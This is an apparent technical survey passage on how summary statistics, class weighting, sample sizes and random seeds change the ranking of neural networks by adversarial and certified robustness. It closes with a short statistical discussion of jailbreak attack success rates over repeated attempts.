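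None of this proves that ACR caused the shift, since these methods don't train on ACR itself, but a literature survey by Sun and colleagues makes the link more plausible. It covers 13 papers published at four leading conferences from 2020 to 2024 that proposed general-purpose smoothing methods and used the procedure of Cohen and colleagues. Ten of them customized the base model and claimed the state of the art, and eight of those ten reported ACR. Seven of the eight had not improved certified accuracy at every radius, so Sun and colleagues count their claims as resting on ACR alone. Some of those researchers may have cared more about large radii, but a reader who saw only the ACR would not know that accuracy at small radii had fallen.

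### A leading score without the hard images

If ACR mostly rewards progress on easy images, then a method that openly neglects the hard ones should also score well. Sun and colleagues tested this by making three changes to Gaussian training:

- After 60 or 70 of the 150 passes through the training data, they permanently removed every image with p below a threshold of 0.4 or 0.5. This left 91% of the images at σ = 0.25, 80% at σ = 0.5 and 58% at σ = 1.
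- They showed the model images with larger estimated radii more often, up to about 1.6 times as often as the hardest remaining ones.
- When the model classified a noisy image correctly, they used an attack to look for noise of the same length that would cause a mistake, because random noise rarely produces a useful training signal on easy images.

The resulting ACR was 0.564, 0.760 and 0.844 at the three noise levels, compared with 0.562, 0.757 and 0.815 for CAT-RS, the best earlier method. The paper concludes that its method consistently beats all the others on CIFAR-10, but its repeat runs clearly support this only at σ = 1. At σ = 0.25, the average over three runs was 0.561, slightly below CAT-RS. On ImageNet, without the second change, the method achieved 85% to 97% of the best earlier method's gain over Gaussian training. Matching the best earlier methods is still enough for the argument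 against ACR, because this method was designed to neglect part of the data.

Their separate tests of each change complicate the story. At σ = 0.25, discarding hard images alone raised ACR from 0.486 to 0.515 with almost no loss at r = 0 (81.3% to 81.2%), and it increased certified accuracy at every larger radius listed. The attack on the noise, used alone, lowered accuracy at r = 0 to 76.7%. At σ = 1, each of these two changes alone cost more than four points at r = 0. Discarding hard training images therefore does not always hurt accuracy on hard test images, and at low noise most of the damage came from the extra effort on easy ones. (At σ = 0.5 the effect of discarding is harder to judge, because the paper gives two different ACR values for Gaussian training, 0.562 in the main comparison and 0.525 in these tests.)

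### The case for ACR

Zhai and colleagues reasonably argued that two models are hard to compare by certified accuracy unless one is better at every radius. ACR equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, so it can rank the models even when the curves cross. It is also easy to interpret, as an average of certified radii that each hold with 99.9% confidence. On 10,000 test images, one should expect no more than about ten overstated radii.

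A defender of ACR could add that the steep rise near p = 1 reflects real differences in guaranteed radius. An image with p = 0.999 has a larger guaranteed radius than one with p = 0.99, and ACR weights every unit of radius equally. This is a good reply to the complaint about "disproportionate" gains, which assumes that p, rather than the radius, is the natural scale for robustness.

But ACR gives every unit of radius equal weight, which is a choice about which perturbations matter. Up to a constant factor, ACR is the probability of a certified correct answer when the perturbation size is uniformly distributed between 0 and 3.8σ. At σ = 1, about 87% of that range lies above 0.5, the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10. The method of Sun and colleagues has the highest ACR, but it falls below Gaussian training if we cap every radius at 0.5. The certified accuracies at 0, 0.25 and 0.5 imply a capped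 mean of about 0.20 for their method and 0.22 for Gaussian training.

ACR also depends on a choice of threshold, because the noise level σ helps set the cap on the certified radius. Increasing σ from 0.25 to 1 raised the ACR of Sun and colleagues' method from 0.564 to 0.844 but lowered its accuracy at r = 0 from 76.6% to 42.0%. Choosing σ by ACR alone would therefore select a model that fails on most unperturbed images.

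Small leads in ACR can also disappear when someone else repeats the measurement. At σ = 0.25, Zhai and colleagues reported an ACR of 0.556 for MACER, their training method, and 0.538 for the best of the hundreds of SmoothAdv models its developers had released. At a radius of 0.75, however, MACER had lower certified accuracy, 43% against 47%. When Sun and colleagues measured the two methods, using released models where they could and retraining otherwise, they got an ACR of 0.529 for MACER and 0.544 for SmoothAdv. Their ranking of the two methods was the reverse of Zhai and colleagues' at all three noise levels.

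### The distribution of p

Sun and colleagues propose reporting the distribution of p over the test set, estimated with a large N. Anyone can then work out certified accuracy for a different number of samples without running the model again. For example, with 100 samples per image, α = 0.01 and σ = 1, an image needs a p of at least 0.81 to be certified at a radius of 0.5. For the model of Sun and colleagues, 31.6% of test images reach that level, so that is its expected certified accuracy. The calculation also works in reverse, from published certified accuracies to the distribution of p.

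At a fixed noise level, each p corresponds to one radius, so this distribution contains the same information as the certified-accuracy curve. It therefore does not settle comparisons in which the curves cross. At every noise level, Gaussian training is best for p between 0.5 and about 0.65, and the other methods overtake it at higher values. Plotting against p does make differences on hard images easy to see, but it compresses those on easy images, because all radii above 2.33σ fall between p = 0.99 and p = 1.

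A single number can also summarize p. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) averages certified accuracy over cut-offs for p spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, to estimate how much a smaller sample lowers accuracy. In the two-class example, with unlimited samples, that average is 0.5 for the constant classifier and 0.8 for the one with p = 0.9, which reverses the ACR ranking. The average still depends on a choice of weights, and here equal steps in p get equal weight.

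Sun and colleagues suggest reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius over all noise levels, for a fixed sample budget. On ImageNet, for example, Cohen and colleagues certified the most inputs at a radius of 0.5 with a noise level of σ = 0.25 (49%), and at a radius of 3 with σ = 1 (12%). However, none of these models achieves the combined curve, because each uses one noise level for every input.

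*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025), a follow-up by three of the same researchers, tries to close that gap. It uses one smoothed model to choose a noise level for each image and a second to classify the image, and certifies the smaller of the two models' radii. It reports certified accuracy at chosen radii. On CIFAR-10, the relative gains over earlier methods of this kind are 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The distribution of p would be less useful here, because the same p corresponds to a different radius at each noise level.

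The case against ACR has no well-known published reply, but researchers still use the measure. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, claim state-of-the-art certified accuracy and ACR. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* treats the two as the important quantities in smoothing. *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising* (2025) divides ACR by σ to put different noise levels on a common scale, but the result is no longer a distance that an attacker has to exceed.

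Several papers from 2026 evaluate models by certified accuracy at stated radii. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports higher values than earlier methods at all six ℓ1 radii it lists for CIFAR-10, from 0.5 to 3, so averaging over that range would give the same ranking. *RRISE* (2026) also looks separately at inputs near the certification boundary, where a small error in p decides whether an input gets a certificate.

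Certified accuracy does not fully solve the problem of the constant classifier. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) adopts it partly so that a model that always predicts the majority class cannot score well unless it is also correct. But such a model is always correct on the majority class, and with enough samples it gets a certificate there every time. If 90% of network traffic is harmless, a detector that never raises an alarm has a certified accuracy of 90% at every radius up to the cap.

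## Which inputs are counted, and how certain the ranking is

The ranking of two models can also change if an evaluator leaves out some test inputs or gives some classes more weight. If the sample is small or each model is trained only once, chance can decide a close ranking.

### Misclassified inputs

Average certified radius assigns a misclassified input a radius of zero, while Bosman et al. and Kielhöfer et al. leave such inputs out of their robustness distributions. These two conventions can rank models differently.

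| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without an attack | 95% | 80% |
| Robust at ε, among correct inputs | 60% | 70% |
| Robust at ε, among all inputs | 57% | 56% |

Model A classifies 95% of inputs correctly and withstands the attack on 60% of those, which is 57% of all inputs. Model B classifies 80% correctly and withstands the attack on 70% of those, which is 56% of all inputs. B therefore leads when only correctly classified inputs are counted, but A leads when all inputs are counted. The order reverses when A's proportional advantage in accuracy (95/80 ≈ 1.19) is larger than B's proportional advantage on correctly classified inputs (70/60 ≈ 1.17).

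Dropping errors also gives each model a different test set. Suppose that, out of 100 inputs, A correctly classifies all 80 that B does, plus 15 more. If A is not robust on any of those 15, its 57 robust inputs are all among the shared 80, and its rate there is 71%, slightly ahead of B's. A's ten-point deficit in the second row could therefore come entirely from hard inputs that are left out of B's rate because B misclassified them. But if A is robust on all 15, its rate on the shared inputs is only 53%. Dropping errors can even make a classifier that always answers "cat" look perfectly robust, because its answer never changes.

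Counting misclassified images as failures favours `net` over `relu_4_1024`, the two digit classifiers from earlier sections, as it did on the first 100 training images. *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions* (Bosman, Münz and colleagues, 2024) measured both on 1,000 training and 1,000 test images, with 100 of each digit in each set. It reports robust accuracies at ε = 0.012 of 94.8% for `net` and 93.9% for `relu_4_1024`. The second figure must exclude misclassified images, because it is higher than the share of images `relu_4_1024` classified correctly, which was 93.5% for the test set and 92.9% for the training set. Counting those images as failures increases `net`'s lead from one point to between five and seven, depending on which set of images the figures describe, and reduces its deficit at ε = 0.04 from 31 points to about 27.

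Counting errors as zero changes low quantiles even more. Kielhöfer and colleagues left errors out and found the two networks equally robust at the 0.05-quantile. On the 1,000 test images, `relu_4_1024` made 65 errors and `net` made 25. The 65 errors are more than 5% of the values for `relu_4_1024`, so counting them as zero makes its 0.05-quantile zero. The 0.05-quantile for `net` stays above zero, so `net` is more robust by this measure.

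If misclassified inputs count as having zero robustness, a model whose error rate exceeds σ has a σ-quantile of zero, however robust it is on other inputs. The quantile then can't distinguish it from other models with error rates above σ. This is the best argument for leaving misclassified inputs out. Doing so keeps accuracy and robustness separate, but the error rate must then be reported alongside the result.

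### Classes

Robust accuracy over a whole test set is a weighted average of the robust accuracies for each class,

R(ε) = Σ wₖ Rₖ(ε),

where wₖ is the share of inputs that belong to class k. CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of images in each class, but the inputs a model meets in use may have a very different mix.

*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) compares seven training methods on CIFAR-10 by average robust accuracy and robust accuracy on the worst class. The table gives AutoAttack results for four of them. TRADES is a popular variant of adversarial training. WAT gives extra training weight to the class with the worst results, and CODAT, the paper's own method, gives more weight to classes with higher losses.

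| Training | Average over classes | Worst class |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 49.5% | 24.5% |
| Standard adversarial training | 47.0% | 18.8% |
| WAT | 46.8% | 30.9% |
| CODAT | 46.6% | 32.3% |

The order by worst class is almost the reverse of the order by average. Across all seven methods, 10 of the 21 pairs change order. Some of the gaps are too small to matter, because each worst-class figure comes from 1,000 test images and has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The reversal between TRADES and CODAT is much larger: TRADES is 3 points ahead by average robustness and 8 points behind by worst-class robustness.

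From the same figures, average robust accuracy over the other nine classes is 52.3% for TRADES and 48.2% for CODAT. If the same class is worst for both, CODAT overtakes TRADES once that class makes up more than about 35% of inputs. CODAT overtakes standard adversarial training at about 13%, just above the class's 10% share of the test set.

Different models are often weakest on the same class. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) scored 22 RobustBench models class by class. "Cat" was the weakest class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models and "automobile" the strongest in 10, and models with higher overall scores tended to have larger gaps between classes. The score is a multiple of the gap between the model's confidence in the correct class and in its closest rival. The paper presents it as a certified lower bound on the ℓ2 perturbation needed to change the answer, but it depends on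 a "temperature" setting that changes a model's confidence without changing any of its answers. A real bound on critical epsilon could not be raised that way, so the scores are better evidence of which classes are weak than of how large a perturbation an attacker needs.

Shah and colleagues also propose a score equal to the mean over classes minus λ times the gap between the best and worst classes. With ten classes, raising only the best class by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the mean and 0.1 to the gap. For any λ above 0.1, the score falls even though no class has become less robust, so it can rank a dominated model higher. The worst-class score never falls unless some class becomes less robust, so it can't rank a dominated model higher.

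In their per-class study, Bosman and colleagues report that the ranking of two networks can also differ between classes, with one network more robust than another on one digit and less robust on a different digit. They compared `net`, `relu_4_1024` and `net_256x4` on each digit, separately for training and test images, and the robustness distributions differed significantly in 58 of the 60 pairwise comparisons. A user who cares mainly about one class therefore needs the distribution for that class.

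Some mistakes are also more harmful than others. Reading a 130 km/h sign as a stop sign is worse than reading it as 120. For this reason, Bosman and colleagues also measured how large a perturbation each network withstands before it mistakes an image of a 9 for one particular wrong digit. An input's ordinary critical epsilon is the smallest of these values over all wrong answers. Excluding harmless mistakes can only raise this minimum, by different amounts for different networks, so the networks' ranking can also change.

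### The same inputs, compared in pairs

A robustness distribution does not record which input has which value. The values for models A and B in the section on summaries could be paired across the same ten images in many ways, including these two.

```
image              1   2   3   4   5   6   7   8   9  10
model A            1   1   2   6   7   8   8   9   9   9
model B, case 1    6  20  22   3   4   4   5   5   5   6
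model B, case 2    3   4   4   6   5   5   5   6  20  22
```

In case 1, A is more robust on seven of the ten images. In case 2, B is more robust on five, A on four, and they tie on one. Each model has the same robustness distribution in both cases, so its mean, median, quantiles and robust accuracy don't change. The mean of the ten differences also stays at 2.0 in B's favour, because it equals the difference between the models' means. But the median difference favours A by 3 in case 1 and B by 1 in case 2.

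A model can dominate another and still have the lower value on most inputs. If M's values on ten inputs are the whole numbers from 2 to 11 and N's are those from 1 to 10, M dominates because each of its values is higher than N's when both lists are sorted. But N has the higher value on eight of the ten inputs if M's value is 2 where N's is 3, 3 where N's is 4, and so on up to 9 where N's is 10.

Counting wins may not produce a ranking. Suppose three models have values (3, 1, 2), (2, 3, 1) and (1, 2, 3) on the same three inputs. The first beats the second on two inputs, the second beats the third on two, and the third beats the first on two, although all three have the same distribution of values. A count of wins measures only how often one model would have been a better choice for an input than one particular alternative.

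Bosman and colleagues measured how far their 12 conventionally trained digit classifiers agree about which images are hard. For each pair of networks, they computed the Spearman correlation using only images that both classify correctly. The correlation is 1 if the two networks put the images in the same order of robustness and around 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Images | Mean correlation | Lowest | Highest |
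|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Test | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

A pair of six-layer networks with similar designs has the highest value on training images. The pair `net` and `relu_4_1024`, whose ranking depends heavily on the summary, has the lowest value in both rows. An image that is fragile for one of them is often robust for the other.

The correlation is lower on test images than on training images for 61 of the 66 pairs. Bosman and colleagues suggest that training makes networks similarly robust on the images they were trained on, but less so on new ones. But all 66 correlations in each row come from the same 100 or so images, so an unusual sample would affect most of them at once.

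These correlations determine how much an evaluator gains by testing both models on the same inputs. If the values have standard deviation s in both models and correlation ρ, the difference between the two means over n shared inputs has a standard error of

s · √(2(1 − ρ)/n).

With s = 0.038, as for one of the digit classifiers, and 100 images per model, the standard error of the difference between the means is 0.0054 if each model has a separate sample. It falls to about 0.0036 if the models share the same images and the correlation is 0.55. (This is a Spearman correlation, which is only a rough substitute for the linear correlation in the formula.) A difference of 0.01 between the means would be 2.8 standard errors with shared images, compared with 1.9 with separate samples.

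Only the inputs on which exactly one model is robust affect the difference in robust accuracy at a single ε. Suppose model M is robust on 600 of 1,000 inputs and model N on 570. If 50 inputs are robust only for M and 20 only for N, chance alone would produce a difference with a standard deviation of about √70 ≈ 8 inputs, so a lead of 30 is convincing. If instead 230 are robust only for M and 200 only for N, the standard deviation is about √430 ≈ 21, and the same lead could easily be luck.

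### Confidence limits for a low quantile

A low quantile depends on only a few of the measured values, so its confidence interval is usually wide. Kielhöfer and colleagues give two ways to calculate this interval. In both, σ is a share of inputs, as it was before the section on randomized smoothing.

The first method makes no assumption about the distribution's shape. Each measured value has a probability σ of falling below the true σ-quantile, so the number of the n values that fall below it follows a binomial distribution. The true quantile lies between the l-th and u-th lowest values whenever at least l but fewer than u values fall below it.

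For n = 100 and σ = 0.05, the expected number of values below the quantile is 5. The binomial probability that 2 to 10 values fall below it is 95.1%, so the interval runs from the 2nd lowest robustness value, which 99% of the sample reaches, to the 11th lowest, which 90% reaches.

Kielhöfer and colleagues say these intervals have at least the stated confidence level, here 95%, but their formula does not achieve that in small samples.

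| Images | Interval for the 0.05-quantile | Actual confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | lowest to 4th lowest | 63% |
| 50 | lowest to 7th lowest | 91% |
| 100 | 2nd to 11th lowest | 95% |
| 200 | 5th to 17th lowest | 95% |

With 20 images, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that all of them lie above the true 0.05-quantile, and the interval then must miss it. This helps explain why, in experiments with fewer than 20 values, the method often ranked one of two equally robust networks above the other. Without an assumption about the shape of the distribution, an evaluator needs at least 72 images before the lowest value is a 97.5% lower limit on the 0.05-quantile; with fewer, the only lower limit that holds with that confidence is zero.

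The second method assumes a log-normal distribution. Let m and s be the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms of the critical epsilons. The limits are

exp(m − t₀.₉₇₅ · s/√n) and exp(m − t₀.₀₂₅ · s/√n),

where the t values are quantiles of a noncentral t distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in both m and s. It has n − 1 degrees of freedom and a noncentrality of 1.645√n when σ = 0.05. For 100 images, the limits are approximately exp(m − 1.98s) and exp(m − 1.37s).

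The paper's text says to take logarithms of the critical epsilons before computing m and s, but its printed formula omits this step. For a network whose critical epsilons have a mean of 0.072 and a standard deviation of 0.038, the printed formula would put the 0.05-quantile at about 1, the full range of a pixel. A log-normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation has a 0.05-quantile of 0.028. Taking logarithms first, a typical sample of 100 gives an interval from about 0.024 to 0.032, compared with about 0.023 to 0.035 for the first method.

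Kielhöfer and colleagues tested both methods on `net`, `net_256x4` and `relu_4_1024`. They drew 1,000 random samples of each size from 10 to 850 values, and named one network more robust only if the two intervals did not overlap. At σ = 0.05, reliably identifying the more robust network required about 100 values per network with the log-normal assumption and at least 200 without it. With either method, samples that were too small usually gave overlapping intervals rather than the wrong ranking.

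These sample sizes are specific to the networks. Only two of the three pairs included a more robust network, and if the difference between two networks were half as large, detecting it would take about four times as many images. The smaller sample size also depends on the distribution being log-normal, which isn't the case for many networks.

A small sample can miss the images on which a network is least robust. On the first 100 training images, `net` withstood ε = 0.012 on every image it classified correctly, but in the larger per-class study it did so on 94.8% of correctly classified images. `net` was chosen for that study because of its high minimum on the smaller sample, and a network chosen for an extreme result will usually have a less extreme one on new images.

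### Testing the difference between two models

Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap is a less sensitive way to compare models than testing the difference directly. If both estimates have the same standard error and come from independent samples, their 95% intervals separate only when the estimates are 3.9 standard errors apart, while a direct test needs a gap of 2.8. The overlap rule therefore requires about twice as many images to detect the same difference, and it doesn't use any extra precision gained by testing both models on the same images.

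Kielhöfer and colleagues also recommend adding images gradually until the intervals separate. This saves computation, but each additional check gives the intervals another chance to separate by luck. Their cautious overlap rule offsets some of that risk. With a direct test, the evaluator would need to fix the number of images in advance or adjust the threshold for repeated checks.

A paired bootstrap gives a confidence interval for the difference itself and works for most summaries:

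1. List each test image with its value for both models, entering zero for a misclassification.
2. Draw n images at random with replacement, keeping each image's two values together.
3. Compute the summary for each model on the drawn images and record the difference.
4. Repeat several thousand times. The middle 95% of the recorded differences is the interval.

In the ten-image example, B's lead in the mean is 2.0 in both cases. The bootstrap standard error of that lead is 2.9 in case 1, where the images that are fragile for A are robust for B, and 1.7 in case 2. Resampling each model's values separately would give the same standard error in both cases.

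The bootstrap works poorly for minimums and very low quantiles. No resample can contain a value lower than the lowest observed, so the interval for a minimum is misleading. The interval for a 0.05-quantile from 100 images depends on only a handful of values. The bootstrap also measures only the uncertainty that comes from the choice of images. If the attacks missed adversarial examples on one of the models, resampling will not correct the error.

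The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test cannot replace an interval for the difference. In its usual form, it tests whether two distributions differ anywhere, in either direction, so the result can be significant even when the distributions cross. In the per-class study, the overall distributions of `net` and `relu_4_1024` differ significantly, yet `net` is ahead at 0.012 and `relu_4_1024` at 0.04. A non-significant result doesn't show that the models are equally robust, because a few very fragile inputs hardly affect the test. The standard version also assumes independent samples, so it is less likely to detect a real difference when both networks see the same images and their values are positively correlated.

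Tests of stochastic dominance have a direction. Nitsure and colleagues test whether their violation ratio, the share of the squared quantile differences that counts against the supposedly better model, is below a chosen threshold. They prove that estimates of such ratios are approximately normal in large samples, which gives the standard error.

*deep-significance* (2022) introduces a software package for comparing neural networks, which includes a related test called almost stochastic order. The test adds an allowance for sampling error to the estimated ratio, and a result below 0.5 still favours the first model. *Kompetencer* (2022), a study of classifiers for job advertisements, used the test to compare all pairs of models over five training runs each, with a stricter significance level to account for the number of comparisons.

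*Kompetencer* applies the test to one score per training run and so compares ways of training, whereas Nitsure and colleagues apply it to one score per output and so compare particular models. Either version could use critical epsilons as the scores, but a favourable result would not rule out a crossing.

### When only the random seed changes

Training a neural network involves random choices, such as its starting weights and the order of the training images. A number called the seed determines these choices, so two runs that differ only in their seeds produce different networks. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) measures how much robustness varies among such networks.

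They trained ten four-layer residual networks on MNIST and ten on photographs of Mars, to detect whether an image shows frost. Training stopped when test accuracy reached 99.4% on MNIST or 84% on Mars. They then gave a verifier up to five minutes to prove each of the first 100 test inputs robust at each of several ℓ∞ perturbation sizes. Certified robustness is the share of inputs it proved robust. They also split the 100 inputs in half and measured the correlation across seeds between results on the two halves. The table includes three of the six perturbation sizes for Mars.

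| Dataset | ε | Mean certified robustness | Standard deviation across seeds | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points | 0.97 |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points | 0.83 |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points | 0.31 |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 0.73 |

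The ordinary accuracy of the MNIST networks had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points. Networks with nearly the same accuracy can therefore differ greatly in certified robustness at one ε.

Much of this spread comes from the choice of summary. Mean certified robustness on MNIST falls by 59 points between perturbation sizes of 0.006 and 0.008, so shifting a network's curve slightly along the size axis changes its score a lot. At that slope, 29 points correspond to a shift of about 0.001, a seventh of the 0.007 perturbation size. The networks' median certified sizes probably differ far less than their scores at 0.007.

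The results also depend on the verifier. An input counts as uncertified if it has an adversarial example or if the verifier ran out of time, so some seeds may have produced networks that are harder to verify rather than less robust.

Le and Cao surveyed 11 papers on certified robustness and recorded the largest improvement in each. These improvements ranged from 2 to 10 percentage points, and none of the papers reported confidence intervals. On each of Le and Cao's own datasets, the largest standard deviation exceeds all of those improvements, so they conclude that the published gains are unconvincing. The missing intervals are a weakness, but the comparison with Le and Cao's standard deviations is weaker evidence. They trained their networks without a robustness objective and tested them at perturbation sizes where certified robustness was changing fast. Networks trained for certified robustness,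 on other datasets and at other perturbation sizes, may vary much less between seeds.

Le and Cao also asked whether a "lucky" seed stays lucky on new inputs. On MNIST it does, with correlations of at least 0.97 between the halves, so the differences between those networks aren't an accident of which 50 images were used. On Mars the correlation was as low as 0.31, which they take as a sign that certified robustness may not generalize. Noise is a simpler explanation, because at ε = 0.0006 the seeds differ by only about 6 points, while a score based on 50 images can have a sampling error of up to 7. With just ten seeds, a measured correlation of 0.31 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8.

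Seed variation matters for a ranking when the evaluator is comparing training methods rather than two finished networks. Confidence intervals over the inputs are enough for choosing between two finished networks, because only the behavior of those two matters. For a claim that one training method is better than another, each training run counts as a single observation, no matter how many images are tested.

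Suppose that method M gives 10 points more certified robustness than method N on average, and both vary between seeds as much as the MNIST networks do at ε = 0.007. The difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of about 41 points. If the variation is roughly normal, N's network scores higher about 40% of the time. For the 10-point difference to equal two standard errors, each method would need about 67 runs. With the 6-point standard deviation between seeds seen at most perturbation sizes on Mars, each would need about three.

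*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) trained ordinary and robust MNIST models with five seeds each. It found that the length of the adversarial perturbation varied less between seeds for one image than between images for one seed, and so used a single seed for each CIFAR-10 model. This is reasonable for describing typical distances but not for ranking models, because averaging over many images reduces the variation between images but not the variation between seeds.

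A single seed has produced a misleading ranking in related work. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares methods for making open-weight models hard to retrain for harmful purposes. Its scores measure harmful behaviour after an attack, so lower is better. In two attack settings, the main results showed RepNoise ahead of the paper's own method, BECON. The paper then repeated both settings with two more seeds.

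| Setting | Method | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 epochs | RepNoise | 15.7 | 44.4 | 36.9 | 32.3 | 36.9 |
| 20 epochs | BECON | 27.5 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ | RepNoise | 9.6 | 46.2 | 42.2 | 32.7 | 42.2 |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ | BECON | 34.3 | 33.1 | 32.9 | 33.4 | 33.1 |

RepNoise does better than BECON only on the first seed, the one reported in the main results. In the second setting, that run is enough to give RepNoise the better mean by 0.7, although BECON has the better median by 9 and does better on the other two seeds.

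## When the per-input value is a probability: random perturbations and repeated attempts

Some evaluations measure how often a model fails on an input instead of how large a perturbation it takes to make the model fail. For an image classifier, the per-input value may be the probability that random noise causes a mistake. For a language model, it may be the probability that the model answers a harmful prompt, since the model can refuse a prompt on the first attempt and answer it on the second. An evaluator then aggregates twice, first over the perturbations or attempts for each input and then over the inputs, and the choice of summary at either step can change which model looks more robust.

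### Random perturbations

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, proposed measuring the probability that a network violates a required property when its input comes from a chosen distribution. They argued that most applications tolerate some risk, and that the distance to the nearest adversarial example says little about how common such examples are. For a noisy image, researchers now call the probability of a correct answer its probabilistic robustness,

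PR(x, γ) = P(f(x + δ) = y),

where δ is a random perturbation of size at most γ. Randomized smoothing also counts votes over noisy copies, but it turns them into a guarantee against every small perturbation.

If an image's critical epsilon is at least γ, its probabilistic robustness is 1. But an image can have a critical epsilon far below γ and still almost never fail under noise. With a linear classifier, an attacker can point the whole perturbation straight at the boundary, while random noise is spread over all d dimensions and typically moves the image towards or away from the boundary by only 1/√d of the noise's ℓ2 length, or about 1/55 for a CIFAR-10 image. If the image lies 0.1 from the boundary, an attack of length 0.1 reaches it. Random noise of length 1 typically moves the image only 0.018 along that direction, and crosses the boundary about once in 70 million draws.

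Plain sampling needs about 100 million draws to estimate a one-in-a-million failure probability with a relative standard error of 10%. Webb and colleagues instead use multi-level splitting, which estimates the chance that the correct class's lead falls below an easily reached threshold, then the chance that it falls below a lower one given that it fell below the first, and so on. The method multiplies these probabilities, so six steps of one in ten give an estimate of one in a million. It stops and returns zero once the estimate drops below a preset minimum, so a result of zero does not prove robustness.

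Trained networks also score much higher under noise than under attack. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ∞ size of 8/255. It scored 99.77% under uniform noise and 23.26% under a PGD attack. When they optimized the noise distribution to cause mistakes, the score under noise fell to 95.56%, so a score for probabilistic robustness depends on the noise distribution as well as on the size γ. They also prove that the worst-case score is never higher than the score under optimized noise, and that the two are equal if the distribution may put all its weight on a single perturbation.

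Drawing more random perturbations closes little of the gap between random noise and adversarial attacks. Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, drew up to 700,000 random perturbations per image for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 networks and counted an image as a failure if any of them caused a mistake. Attacks still caused mistakes on far more images than random noise did, except at large ε.

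### Whether noise and attacks rank models alike

In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 13 training methods under both noise and attacks, using 229 models. They conclude that adversarial training generally beats training on noise by both measures. But they measure noise robustness only on images that a model classifies correctly, and robustness to attacks on all images. The following results are for six of their CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture. The last two columns multiply the score for correctly classified images by ordinary accuracy, so that misclassified images count as failures. CLP is a variant of adversarial training, and AT-PR adapts adversarial training to target noise robustness.

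| Training | Accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Noise 0.03, correct images only | Noise 0.03, all images | Noise 0.12, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 44.0% | 99.7% | 86.1% | 82.4% |
| PGD | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 83.5% | 79.5% |
| TRADES | 83.3% | 49.0% | 99.6% | 83.0% | 78.8% |
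| CLP | 81.5% | 49.1% | 99.5% | 81.1% | 77.0% |

With misclassified images included, the networks trained normally or with noise beat all the adversarially trained ones at a noise size of 0.03 (about 8/255), because their accuracy on unperturbed images is higher. At 0.12, they fall well behind. Adversarial training is therefore better against large noise, but at 0.03 it looks better only when misclassified images are left out.

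The two measures rank the adversarially trained networks in nearly opposite order, and networks that were more robust to attacks tended to be slightly less robust to noise. The full comparison includes seven such networks, counting AT-PR, which makes 21 pairs. If both measures use only correctly classified images, 20 pairs change order between AutoAttack and noise of size 0.03, and the other pair ties under noise. The seven noise scores differ by at most 0.4 points, so some of these reversals may be due to chance. At noise size 0.12, where the scores differ by up to 2.2 points, 18 pairs still change order.

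For the second aggregation, over images, an evaluator can report either the mean probability or the share of images that stay correct under at least, say, 99% of perturbations. PGD training has a higher mean than TRADES (99.63% against 99.55%), but TRADES has a higher share (98.2% against 98.0%). These differences are too small to matter, but the two summaries can disagree for the same reason that a mean and robust accuracy at one ε can.

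### Repeated attempts on one prompt

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt has a probability p of getting a harmful answer on each attempt. If attempts are independent and p stays the same, the model refuses k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The prompt therefore fails within k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Averaging over prompts gives the attack success rate at k attempts,

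S(k) = 1 − E[(1 − p)^k].

In a hypothetical comparison of two language models, model A has p = 0.02 on every prompt, and model B has p = 0.5 on a tenth of prompts and 0 on the rest.

| Attempts per prompt | Model A | Model B | Safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 5.0% | A |
| 5 | 9.6% | 9.7% | A |
| 6 | 11.4% | 9.8% | B |
| 10 | 18.3% | 10.0% | B |
| 100 | 87% | 10% | B |

The order changes between the fifth and sixth attempts. After that, nearly all of B's vulnerable prompts have failed and the rest never will, while any prompt that has not yet failed on A could still fail on a later attempt.

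As with critical epsilon, the ranking can reverse only if the two models' distributions cross. The spread of p across prompts also affects S(k), which is highest for a given one-attempt rate when every prompt has the same p. For example, a model with p = 0.05 on every prompt reaches 99.4% at 100 attempts, while a model that always fails on 5% of prompts and never on the others stays at 5% regardless of the number of attempts.

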